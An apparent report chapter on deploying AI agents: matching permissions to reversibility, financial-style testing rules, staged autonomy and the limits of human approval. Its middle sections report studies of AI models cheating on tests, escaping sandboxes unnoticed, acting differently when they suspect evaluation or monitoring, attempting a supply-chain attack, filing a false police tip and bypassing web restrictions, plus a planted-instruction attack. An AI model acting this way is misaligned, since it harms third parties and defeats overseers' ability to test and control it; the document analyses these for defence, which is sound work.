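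In September 2010 the SEC approved a pilot to "set forth clearer standards and curtail discretion" in cancelling trades (Federal Register, 2012). Under those standards, the New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six of the stocks it reviewed after Knight's malfunction, or about 4%.

One of the six was Wizzard Software, which rose to $14.76 after closing at $3.50 the day before, according to City A.M.'s *Technical glitch forces NYSE to cancel trades*. Mondo Visione reports that the exchange cancelled trades in it at $4.68 or more. The exchange therefore undid any sale to Knight at $14 but let any at $4.60 stand, although Knight had wanted neither. Schapiro of the SEC, quoted in CMS's *SEC* (2012), said that clearly defined rules had given the market certainty about which trades could be broken.

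Exchanges have reason to limit cancellations, though this may seem harsh on Knight, which nearly failed because of trades that everyone knew were mistakes. If an exchange cancelled whatever a firm called a mistake, the firm could wait to see how prices moved, keep the profitable trades and disown the rest. Requiring proof of a fault would stop that abuse, but cancellation would still reduce the cost of having poor controls. In the example of two firms deciding whether to deploy first, cancellation lowers L, the loss a firm expects from its own accidents, and so makes deploying before the controls are ready more attractive.

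Cancelling trades also moves the loss to someone else. A person who sold shares to Knight and spent the money on other shares would get the original shares back and might have to sell the new ones at a loss. The price threshold limits this harm to people who should have suspected that something was wrong, since few sellers expect to get four times yesterday's price.

Strict rules on cancellation did not make Knight careful. Still, a company that relies on undoing its agent's mistakes should consider who bears the loss. When it restores its own files from its own backup, nobody else loses anything. But a supplier asked to return a payment, or a customer asked to give up a price the agent offered, would bear part of the loss and may refuse.

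### Matching permissions to what can be undone

A deployer can sort an agent's possible actions by who can undo them and for how long. The permissions in the table below are suggestions for a typical company.

| Action | Who can undo it | For how long | Suggested permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a file that has version history | The company | As long as it keeps old versions | Act alone, with no access to the history |
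| Delete data, with a delay | The company | Until the delay ends | Request deletion, with no power to shorten the delay |
| Queue a payment, with a hold | The company | Until the bank releases it | Act alone within spending limits |
| Send a payment immediately | The recipient or the bank, if willing | Uncertain | Small sums to approved recipients only |
| Trade shares | The exchange, if the price was far enough off | A short time after the trade | Hard limits on every order and on the total |
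| Change a booking that affects another person | The business that runs the booking system | Until the event takes place | Ask a person first |
| Send confidential data outside the company | Nobody | Never | No access to a tool that can do it |

For the first three rows, the agent may act alone if the company can undo the action without anyone else's help and will notice a mistake before the time to undo it runs out. A company that checks its deletion log every Monday, for example, needs to delay deletions by more than seven days. When either condition fails, the company should block the action, require approval or change the system so that the action becomes reversible. Changing the system is often the cheapest option over time, because the agent can then keep working without interruption.

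The booking row comes from an Australian case of August 2026. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an assistant that a user had asked to reserve gym classes. The assistant removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse the change. The gym could perhaps have restored the customer's place, but only if it found out before the class. That customer had no dealings with the agent and no reason to check.

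Damage also continues while data is being restored. PocketOS eventually got all its data back, but its customers spent a Saturday without their bookings. A company should therefore measure how long a full restoration takes. If it takes two days and the business can survive only two hours without the data, the company should class deletion as irreversible, however good the backup is.

Permissions that look harmless separately can also be dangerous together. Reading a customer file changes nothing, and a company can correct most mistaken e-mails with a second one. But an agent that can do both can send the file to a stranger, and the company cannot undo that disclosure. The company can prevent this by splitting the work between two agents: one that can read the file but cannot send e-mail, and another that sends e-mail but receives only the details each message needs.

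## Testing before release and widening autonomy in stages

Limits and permissions reduce the damage an agent can do, but they don't show whether it does its job properly. European trading firms have to test whether an algorithm works properly before it places its first live order and after every material change. Companies can copy most of these tests for an agent, but passing them is weaker evidence that an agent will work properly than that a conventional algorithm will.

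### The testing duties in RTS 6

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known as RTS 6, requires a firm to settle how it will develop and test a trading algorithm before releasing it. Under Article 5, a person designated by senior management must authorise the release, and the tests must show that the algorithm does nothing unintended, follows the trading venue's rules and keeps working in a stressed market without adding to the disorder. Article 7 requires the firm to run nearly all of these tests in an environment separate from the one it trades in.

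Conformance testing under Article 6 checks that a firm's orders interact correctly with the trading venue's matching software and that its algorithm can process the data the venue sends back. An agent that pays suppliers needs a similar test with its bank. Suppose the bank takes a minute to confirm a payment, but the agent's software waits only 30 seconds, treats the payment as failed and sends it again. A test against a simulated slow bank would expose this fault before the agent paid a real supplier twice. Trading firms must repeat conformance testing when the venue materially changes its system. Knowing when to retest is harder for an agent that uses websites, because their owners redesign them without telling the agent's deployer.

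For the first release, Article 8 requires the firm to set limits in advance on the number of securities the algorithm trades, the price, value and number of its orders, its positions, and the number of venues it uses. For a payment agent, the equivalent might be ten suppliers, 200 euros per payment, 5,000 euros a day and one bank account. The article has no timetable for raising the limits, so the firm has to decide what evidence would justify raising them.

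In the Article 10 stress tests, the firm runs its systems at twice the highest volume of messages and of trades that it reached in the past six months. ESMA accepts that trades are harder to simulate than messages, because a trade involves every step from creating the order to processing the completed transaction, so it asks only for reasonable assurance on trades. The firm's controls must also withstand the load. This part of the test matters most for agents, because a model can usually read twice as many invoices, but the person who approves its payments may not keep up.

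Article 9 of RTS 6 requires the firm to review its algorithms, governance and compliance once a year and write a validation report. Risk management staff are primarily responsible for the report, internal auditors review it if the firm has any, and senior management must approve it. The firm must then fix any deficiencies. ESMA expects the firm to go through RTS 6 article by article and state whether it complies with each. A year is a long interval for an agent, though, because the provider may have replaced the model several times between reports.

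A firm also has to decide what counts as a single unit to test. ESMA warns that some firms may treat many instruments and venues as a single strategy, while others may claim to have thousands of strategies. It therefore identifies a strategy by a defined objective and by trading behaviour that a supervisor can observe. Similarly, one model may pay invoices in one department and answer customers in another, and success at the first job is little evidence that it will succeed at the second. The sensible unit to test is the model together with its instructions, tools and purpose.

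### Changes that call for a new test

ESMA lists six types of change that should make a firm consider a new test. The right-hand column gives rough equivalents for an agent that pays suppliers.

| Type of change | ESMA's examples | Equivalent for a payment agent |
|---|---|---|
| Logic or decision rules | A new way of setting price, timing or quantity | Rewritten standing instructions |
| Execution behaviour | Different order types, slicing or routing | A new tool, or permission to pay in instalments |
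| Scope | New instruments, venues or asset classes | Suppliers in another country |
| Risk controls | New thresholds, kill switch logic or alert triggers | A higher cap on each payment |
| External dependencies | A new outside provider or data feed, or new access arrangements | A new model version or a new source of invoices |
| Adaptive capabilities | Retraining or modifying a machine-learning component | Further training on the company's own records |

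Changes that don't alter the agent itself are easy to overlook. Raising its payment cap, for example, leaves the model unchanged but means the same mistake can cost more. Trading firms must approve every material change and record when they made it.

ESMA also warns that small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. For example, if a firm loosens a threshold by 2% a month, the threshold will be 27% looser after a year, even though no single change seemed large enough to test. The firm can catch this by comparing each new version with the last one it fully tested rather than the previous one. An agent that keeps notes from earlier jobs and reads them before the next one can drift even without an update.

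### When the provider changes the model

A new model version is probably the biggest change on the list, and the one deployers control least. According to ESMA, a trading firm that buys its algorithm from someone else remains "fully and solely responsible" for meeting the rules, and its contract must give it enough information to prove its compliance. A deployer that applied this standard to an agent would need notice from the provider before each update and would run its own tests.

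Newer versions of a model do not reliably behave better than older ones. The AI Security Institute, a research body in the British government, tested models for cheating, which it defines as taking a shortcut that is outside the task's scope or against the rules. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports the results for three OpenAI models. GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of 475 runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and GPT-5.6-Sol in 12.6%. Differences of this size could be due to chance, so they are not clear evidence of improvement.

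Published test results may also describe a different system from the one a company will use. AISI tested whether Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 could escape from a simulated sandbox (an isolated environment) without setting off an alarm. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), this was a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. In the weakest sandbox, the model refused to try in 64% of runs. When it did try, it escaped unnoticed 45% of the time, which is about 16% of all runs. Neither rate can be used to predict how often the released model would misuse a company's bank account.

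A careful deployer could handle a new version in four steps:

1. Stay on the old version until the tests are finished, if the provider allows this.
2. Run the new version on saved jobs in a copy of the company's systems, including every job that an earlier version got wrong.
3. Let the new version work on live jobs beside the old one, with no power to act, and compare their decisions.
4. Release it with tight limits, and have a person approve its actions until it has earned more autonomy.

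The second step needs little staff time, because the company already knows the right answers. The third also needs fairly little. If the two versions agree on 980 of 1,000 invoices, staff need to examine only the other 20, though they will miss any mistake that both versions make. Providers eventually retire old versions, so a company can only postpone this work.

### Why a pass proves less about an agent

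A conventional trading algorithm will usually make the same decision when it receives the same data twice, so one test is generally enough for that case. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so an agent built on one can pass a test and later fail the same test. An agent that handles a particular invoice correctly nine times in ten has a 90% chance of passing one test of it and a 59% chance of passing five in a row.

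An agent can also pass in a way the tester didn't intend. In AISI's cheating tests, the models had to find a hidden "flag" within set limits. According to Constantin, all five models sometimes went outside those limits, for example by searching the web for the answer or probing the software that ran the test. Anthropic's two models did this in 9.1% and 7.8% of runs, less often than OpenAI's three. When AISI asked the models about it afterwards, they said it was wrong less than half the time. A tester who counted only the flags would have overestimated the models' skill. Similarly, a payment agent that marked every invoice as matched without opening the delivery records would pass any test in which all the invoices were genuine.

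A harder problem is that models often suspect they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in one test, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

That figure alone doesn't make the test worthless, because the test misleads only if the model is less suspicious during ordinary work and its suspicion changes what it does. A model that is equally suspicious in both settings has no special reason to behave better in the test. There is some evidence that suspicion changes behavior, since 凤凰网 reports that AISI found models sometimes behaved differently depending on whether they were monitored.

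Anthropic has looked for signs that awareness of being tested affects its models' choices, using tools that read the models' internal activity and another model that scores the readings. The scoring linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post by cheema (2026), reports these figures and objects that Anthropic gives neither the direction nor the size of the effect. The objection seems right, because a deployer who knows only that awareness affected some choice can't tell how far to discount a good test result. Other providers' models can also detect tests, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, citing work by Neo Research on Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

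A model that suspects it is being tested can also behave worse. In July 2026, during one of AISI's own cyber tests, Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack (one that reaches its targets through software they rely on) against real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Models from other providers gave similar results. A company's agent could therefore treat a live system carelessly because it wrongly believes the system is simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning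 mentions a simulation, and deployers should do the same.

Testers can read a model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, but this is becoming less reliable. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models that AISI had tested earlier was about six minutes. A model that can do this much unwritten reasoning may also suspect a test without revealing it in writing. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind these findings, concludes that many properties that help monitors catch an agent are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

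### Tests that reached real websites

Letting an agent use real websites makes a test less artificial, but the agent's mistakes then affect the people who run those sites. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four kinds of unintended action. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, worked around restrictions to reach data that required an access token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past the limits of its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies.

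*Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) adds that the server belonged to a university and that the form, which Claude filled in with an invented tip, belonged to a police department. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the tip went to a Philadelphia police site on unsolved murders, and the police called the two months Anthropic took to detect and report it "unacceptable".

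Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than its earlier security incidents. That may well be true, but Rijo points out that the company doesn't give the number of incidents, the number of transcripts it reviewed or the share of runs affected. Without those numbers, outsiders can't calculate a failure rate.

Anthropic then suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that new monitoring tools reliably catch such behaviour. The tools blocked every case in its report, Rijo writes, though this is an easy test because Anthropic already knew about those cases. The suspension makes the evaluations safer but less realistic, since customers' agents presumably still use the web.

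A test environment that is meant to be offline may still be connected to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines the three break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July, along with a fourth. In each, Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test environment connected. Anthropic found the first three by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed a batch of tests that also had internet access, including the fourth case. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review 9.2 million of them, and found nothing else as severe. Most deployers couldn't search on that scale, so they should try to reach an outside website from the test environment before putting an agent in it.

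AISI had given its agents internet access to match the tools a real attacker would have. After the July attack, it paused its riskiest cyber tests. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI resumed most of its testing around the start of October, after it had tightened internet access, begun monitoring tests as they run and reassessed their design.

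### Utah's pilot for acne prescriptions

Because tests are either artificial or risky, a company also has to learn from an agent's first real cases while someone is still checking them. A pilot in Utah does this in stages. On 5 October 2026, with the state's approval, Nolla Health began using an AI to issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, which the company describes as a first in the US. Becker's Hospital Review, in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026), describes how the supervision loosens:

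| Patients | What a doctor does | Can the doctor stop a bad prescription? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Approves every prescription | Yes |
| 101 to 500 | Reviews decisions afterwards | No, but can correct it |
| After the 500th | Checks a weekly sample | No, and will never see most of them |

The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, so even a bad choice has limited consequences. Article 8 of RTS 6 similarly keeps the first mistakes small. Utah had also started with an easier task by letting another company's AI renew patients' existing prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines for chronic conditions.

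A company that copies this design should decide in advance what happens when the doctor, or whoever checks the agent, finds a mistake. If the agent moves to the next stage after 100 cases regardless of what the checks find, the checks have no effect on when it gains more autonomy. For example, the company could restart the count after each serious mistake or extend the stage.

### What a run without failures proves

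Suppose an agent fails in a fraction *p* of cases, and a failure in one case doesn't affect the chance of failure in another. The probability that it gets through *n* cases without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An agent with a 1% failure rate therefore has a 4.9% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of a perfect record over 300 cases. At the conventional 95% confidence level, such a record rules out failure rates above about 1%, but not rates around 1% or lower. At 1,000 actions a day, a 1% failure rate means ten failures a day on average.

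Even with a perfect record, the true failure rate could be as high as roughly three divided by the number of cases. The table assumes a reviewer spends three minutes on each case.

| Cases without a failure | Highest failure rate still possible | Failures at 1,000 actions a day | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30 a day | 5 hours |
| 300 | 1% | 10 a day | 15 hours |
| 500 | 0.6% | 6 a day | 25 hours |
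| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 a day | 150 hours |
| 1.1 million | 0.0003% | 1 a year | 55,000 hours |

The first and third rows match the ends of Utah's first two stages. Checking the cases in the last row would take one reviewer about 30 years, so no company can show by supervision alone that an agent almost never fails. One failure in 300 cases is consistent with a failure rate of up to about 1.6%, and bringing that limit back to 1% would take roughly 470 cases in total with no second failure.

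These figures measure how often an agent fails but not how large the failures are, so a company also needs limits. If an agent may pay at most 200 euros at a time, ten wrong payments a day cost at most 2,000 euros. Even 300 clean cases do not prove that the agent is safe, so the company can set its first cap by calculating how much it could lose at the highest failure rate consistent with its record. It can then raise the cap as the record grows.

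Reviewing a random sample of an agent's actions each week can reveal a sudden decline but will often miss rare faults. If the agent takes 7,000 actions a week and a reviewer checks 50 of them, a jump in the failure rate to 10% will almost certainly show up in the first week. At a failure rate of 1%, a week's sample has only a 39% chance of containing a failure. At 0.1%, the chance is 5%, even though the agent fails seven times a week. A company that worries about rare failures should direct some of its reviews at unusual cases, such as new suppliers and large sums.

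### When later cases differ from the first ones

The calculation assumes that later cases resemble the tested ones, which can be false in many ways. Knight Capital's staged installation revealed nothing because customers weren't yet using the new code. If one patient in 1,000 has a condition that makes the usual acne treatment unsafe, there is a 61% chance that none of the first 500 patients has it. Similarly, a payment agent that starts work in March may process its first year-end invoices nine months after people stopped approving its payments.

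Attackers make the problem worse because they choose which cases the agent sees. If one wording in a thousand persuades the agent to pay a fraudster, its failure rate on honest invoices will still look excellent, but an attacker who finds that wording can use it every time. Testing on ordinary cases can't rule this out, however many there are. The company needs separate tests in which people try to deceive the agent, and limits that hold even when the agent is deceived.

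Failures can also happen together. For an agent that handles 1,000 cases a day, an average failure rate of 1% could mean ten failures every day, or 1,000 failures on one day in a hundred, when the bank changes its interface or a supplier list fails to load. Three hundred supervised cases from a single morning would reveal almost nothing about the second pattern. Spreading those cases over several weeks, including the end of a month, takes no extra review time.

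The record also includes only the failures that the reviewer notices. If the reviewer notices half of them, the true failure rate could still be about 2% after 300 apparently clean cases. Some failures can't be seen at the time of the review, such as a skin reaction that appears two weeks after the doctor approved the prescription.

A new model version is the clearest case where an agent's past record stops being reliable evidence, since that record describes a different system. Starting again from zero may be too strict if the change is small and the new version produces the same results as the old one on nearly all saved jobs. But carrying over the whole record would be too lenient, because the company would in effect be giving an untested agent the permissions of a tested one.

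### What each stage costs when a rival skips it

A careful company loses much more to a hasty one at some stages than at others. Testing before release delays the launch, which gives a rival the head start described in the earlier example of two firms. Six weeks of testing could cost far more in lost business than in wages.

Requiring approval for every action delays a company less than it may fear, because the agent is already serving customers. At three minutes a case, one person can approve about 140 actions in a seven-hour day, so 300 cases take a little over two days and 3,000 take about a month. A rival without approvals could meanwhile handle 1,000 actions a day, but the company could recover most of that time by adding reviewers. Four would finish the 3,000 cases in under six days. Reviewing actions afterward doesn't slow customers down, and a weekly sample of 50 takes two and a half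 hours.

Low limits do more harm to a company that competes on scale. If its agent may serve only 50 customers a day while a rival's serves everyone, extra staff can't make up the difference. Retesting delays every update. If the provider releases a new version every two months and the tests take two weeks, the company uses an older model than a rival that skips the tests for nearly a quarter of the time. Companies will therefore probably drop retesting first, particularly if the previous three updates caused no trouble.

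AI developers face the same choice with their own models. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have released some models to selected partners first, slowed other releases and paused some training, "but neither is stopping". Both have signed a joint letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. While its internal tests are offline, Anthropic can't grade Claude on live websites, though a less scrupulous competitor can still test its own models that way. AISI could pause its riskiest tests more easily than these companies because it has no product to sell.

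Utah approved the stages, and another company that wanted its AI to write first prescriptions there would presumably need approval too. If so, Nolla Health can pay a doctor to check 100 patients without worrying that a local rival will skip this check and launch first.

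## Approvals, warnings and alarms that depend on people

The first stage of Utah's pilot protects patients only if the doctor who approves each prescription would notice a bad one. Companies that keep a "human in the loop" likewise assume that whoever approves an agent's actions would notice a bad one. But in May 2022 a trader at Citigroup in London received 711 warnings about a single trade and went ahead with it.

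### Citigroup's $444 billion mistake

Two British regulators fined Citigroup's London broker in May 2024, and each described what had happened in a *Final Notice* (2024). They were the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises large financial firms.

On 2 May 2022, a bank holiday in the UK, the trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of a client's trade. One of the tools for building a basket (a group of orders in many stocks) was unavailable, so the trader entered the basket directly in the order management system. The screen had separate fields for the basket's value and the number of units of a share index, and the trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the system created orders to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 stocks, more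 than 7,000 times the intended amount.

The trader checked the size of the order. The field they looked at normally multiplied the number of units by the index price, but the price feed was down and the software used −1 instead, so the field displayed −58,000,000, which looked right. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct value.

At 8:56 a window opened listing 711 warnings, with only 18 visible at a time. According to the PRA, 65 were hard blocks and the rest were soft. The window offered two choices, "Override soft warnings" and "Cancel all", and the trader could pick the first without scrolling. The warning about the basket's total value was at the bottom of the list and showed no figure because the price feed was missing.

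The trader overrode the soft warnings, but the hard blocks cancelled 58 orders worth $248 billion because each exceeded $2 billion or 200 million shares. A final window then showed the correct total for the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". Neither regulator explains why the trader went ahead despite that figure. Perhaps someone who has just dismissed one window treats the next as a formality.

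The table follows the basket through Citigroup's systems, using the FCA's rounded figures.

| Stage | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as entered | 349 | $444 billion |
| Cancelled by hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Sent on after the trader overrode the soft blocks | 291 | $196 billion |
| Rejected for missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended automatically during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
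| Still free to trade | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Shares actually sold | Parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

The amount sold was relatively small because the algorithm was spreading the orders over the day. At 9:07 the trader opened a risk system to check a colleague's booking and saw a rapidly growing position of −$800 million instead of the +$1.075 billion they expected. Cancelling the basket took several attempts, and the last succeeded at 9:10:30, almost 14 minutes after the first orders went out.

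Citigroup sold shares in 13 countries, including Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden. An index of European shares outside the UK fell by just over 4% within five minutes. The regulators, the FCA and the PRA, say only that the fall coincided with Citigroup's orders. The episode became known as a Nordic flash crash, but neither regulator gives a separate figure for the Nordic markets. Citigroup lost $48 million. The FCA fined it £27.8 million and the PRA £33.9 million, after discounts of 30% for settling.

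A hard block on the basket's total value would have stopped the whole trade. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, but the firm had not introduced it in London. It added one there 11 days after the mistake, with a $4 billion limit. That limit is nearly 70 times the $58 million the trader intended to trade, so an error that raised the total to $3 billion would still get through.

### Alerts on a covering desk

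Citigroup also had two teams whose job was to notice this kind of problem. Within six seconds of the first orders, its trading software produced 284 alerts, one for each order above $25 million. The team that normally monitored these alerts was on scheduled leave and had handed over, eight minutes before the trade, to a desk that usually monitored outside clients' orders. That desk escalated none of the alerts. When share prices fell, the desk's staff answered clients' questions about the fall and looked for the cause by ringing other trading desks and reading newswires, although their own monitoring system showed it.

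The second team's software had filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders. The team e-mailed the covering desk at 9:31, 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the basket. It got no reply and followed up four hours later.

According to the PRA, Citigroup had an earlier warning in 2018, when it lost $2.7 million after staff did not notice an alert about a rejected order until the market had closed. The monitoring software did not rank alerts by size, so staff dealt with them one after another. Citigroup concluded at the time that it should rank them.

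The automatic suspensions worked much better. They held back 242 orders worth $163 billion, some because orders were arriving too quickly, without anyone having to read anything. But one of these controls, which suspended a stock once its price had moved 15%, was too loose. Staff had raised the threshold from 5% when the pandemic unsettled markets in March 2020, and nobody had reviewed it since.

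### How often people approve an agent's requests

An agent's permission request works like a soft block. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users of its coding agent accepted 93% of these requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the figure at 97%.

A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. If 97 of every 100 commands are safe, a perfect reviewer approves 97. The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented to them, so they seem to read requests that give them something to judge. Many of those rejections may reflect taste rather than danger, though.

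People approve fewer steps individually as they gain experience. According to a summary of Anthropic's autonomy study on jc-aiwiki, new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with at least 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. The interruption rate also rises with experience, from 5% to about 9%. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* describes this as a shift from checking each action to stepping in when something seems unusual. This is a sensible way to supervise work that can be undone, but it would not have helped PocketOS, which lost its database in nine seconds.

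*Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that repeated approval can come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving, so it may not reflect trust. Some users turn approval requests off, and according to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start that way. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request didn't make clear what the command would do. For example, a request to run "setup.py" looks routine, but the script can contain any instruction.

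### How many errors they catch

Researchers have to plant errors to measure how often people catch them. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

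Anthropic's automatic checker, a separate AI model that reads each command before it runs, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers approved 800 of those 937 and caught six that the checker missed, so using both would have blocked 943 and let 110 through. The testers had no code of their own at risk, so developers working on a live system might do better. Anthropic also had an interest in showing that the checker worked well, because it was about to make it the default.

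In Anthropic's March tests, the checker did less well on a harder set of cases, missing 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. It usually recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. The company wrote that relying on the checker is "arguably a regression" for someone who already reviews every action carefully.

People judge an agent's requests better when there are fewer of them and they know that judging them is their job. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. Those who had to approve every action still allowed 40% of the actions that went beyond the task. Not all of these approvals were serious errors. Nearly everyone let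 the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, and excluding that call lowers the share to 32%. But about a third also let it read private messages or permanently delete an old timesheet.

A reviewer's ability to catch a harmful action depends heavily on the information in the approval request. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A planted instruction leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, and some steps later the agent asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so a reviewer who sees only this last request has no reason to refuse.

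In one experiment, 80 volunteers each received 12 requests, half of them unsafe, in one of four formats. With an ordinary prompt, the volunteers approved 55% of the unsafe requests. Adding the exact details of the action reduced this to 43%, and adding the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps reduced it to 33%. The fourth format combined the same facts as the log into one statement of what the action would do, noting, for example, that an attachment came from raw invoice rows. Volunteers who saw this format approved 24% of the unsafe requests.

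The step from 33% to 24% could be chance, and the researchers had not registered their analysis in advance. The overall drop from 55% to 24% is much more convincing. But approval of legitimate requests fell from 92% to 86%, and the typical decision took 33 seconds instead of 16. At Citigroup, a single line saying that the basket was worth $444 billion would have been more useful to the trader than the log of 711 warnings.

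Some errors show no visible sign that anything is wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) watched 36 people program with an agent that sometimes produced a hidden defect and sometimes an obvious failure. Participants readily noticed the obvious failures but often missed the hidden defects, while feeling confident in their checking. In earlier interviews, one person described how success had made them less attentive: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

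None of these studies followed professional reviewers through months of real work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes the same problem across the field, where most research is either conceptual or uses artificial tasks. In real work, far fewer than half of requests are bad, which probably makes the bad ones harder to catch.

### Nine reviewers for 1,000 actions an hour

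At 30 seconds a decision, one reviewer can handle 120 actions an hour. A company whose agents take 1,000 actions an hour would need nine reviewers to check every action, or ten if each reviewer rests for ten minutes an hour. If the agents work around the clock, the company would need three shifts of ten.

The studies suggest that a considered decision takes about 30 seconds. The table applies their decision times to the same 1,000 actions. The two studies' error rates are not directly comparable because the tasks differed.

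| Kind of review | Time per decision | Reviewers needed | Bad actions approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action, Yan | 8 seconds | 3 | 40% |
| Ordinary prompt, Hossain and colleagues | 16 seconds | 5 | 55% |
| Statement of consequences, Hossain and colleagues | 33 seconds | 10 | 24% |
| Full log, Hossain and colleagues | 39 seconds | 11 | 33% |

Ten reviewers with the best display would still miss about a quarter of the bad actions, even if they stayed as alert as volunteers who made only 12 decisions. Anthropic's testers caught very little after their 50th decision, which a reviewer making 120 decisions an hour reaches in 25 minutes.

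The volunteers with an ordinary prompt also refused 8% of legitimate requests. If one action in 1,000 is bad, reviewers who behaved the same way would refuse about 83 good actions an hour and stop fewer than half of the bad ones. Real reviewers would presumably learn to refuse less often, but they would then catch fewer bad actions.

Breeden told central bankers in June that relying on a person to approve every agent action was "unlikely to be realistic". The arithmetic supports this for any agent that works at scale. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) adds that oversight can cost enough to undermine the reason for using an agent. Competition makes human approval even harder to sustain. Anthropic reports that business users who adopted the automatic checker completed about 25% more code changes. Those users may already have been on busier teams, but a manager who reads that figure will find it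 hard to justify keeping nine reviewers.

### Asking only about rare, irreversible actions

Careful human review is practical if a company requires it for far fewer actions. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million tool calls, 0.8% looked irreversible. If only those needed review, 1,000 actions an hour would produce eight reviews, and one person could spend seven minutes on each.

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes using software to sort the actions. The software first refuses any action on a forbidden list, then allows any on a low-risk list, and sends the rest to a person. Which list an action goes on depends on its impact and reversibility, as in the five-country guidance. For an agent that pays suppliers, software might refuse any change to a supplier's bank details, allow payments into a queue that the bank holds overnight, and ask a person about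 an immediate payment to a new supplier.

Anthropic has the most to gain from fewer approvals, but it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) goes further and argues for supervision throughout the work, because testers cannot foresee every sequence of actions and a review of the finished output misses errors. These are good reasons to have someone watch what an agent is doing overall, but they don't require that person to approve each step. Someone busy approving steps has little time to watch the work as a whole.

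People do not necessarily review requests more carefully when they receive fewer of them. A third group in Yan's study first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" as the rule for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" 81% of the time. They then received about 11 requests each instead of 18, yet approved two-thirds of the out-of-scope actions they were asked about. Yan recruited some of this group later than the others, so the comparison is not fully randomised. It's unclear why the group was so lenient, but they may have felt that setting the rules had already dealt with the danger.

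Sorting also fails if the software misclassifies an action. Sending the file of raw invoices would probably count as a routine e-mail to an approved recipient, so no one would be asked to approve it.

For the few requests that remain, Hossain and colleagues' results suggest showing the reviewer the original instruction, the exact action and its combined effect, using records the agent cannot alter. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends adding whether the action can be undone. The company could also copy Anthropic's method and occasionally plant harmless fakes of dangerous requests. If a reviewer approves three of the first five fakes, the company knows that the approval step is not protecting it.

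### OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026

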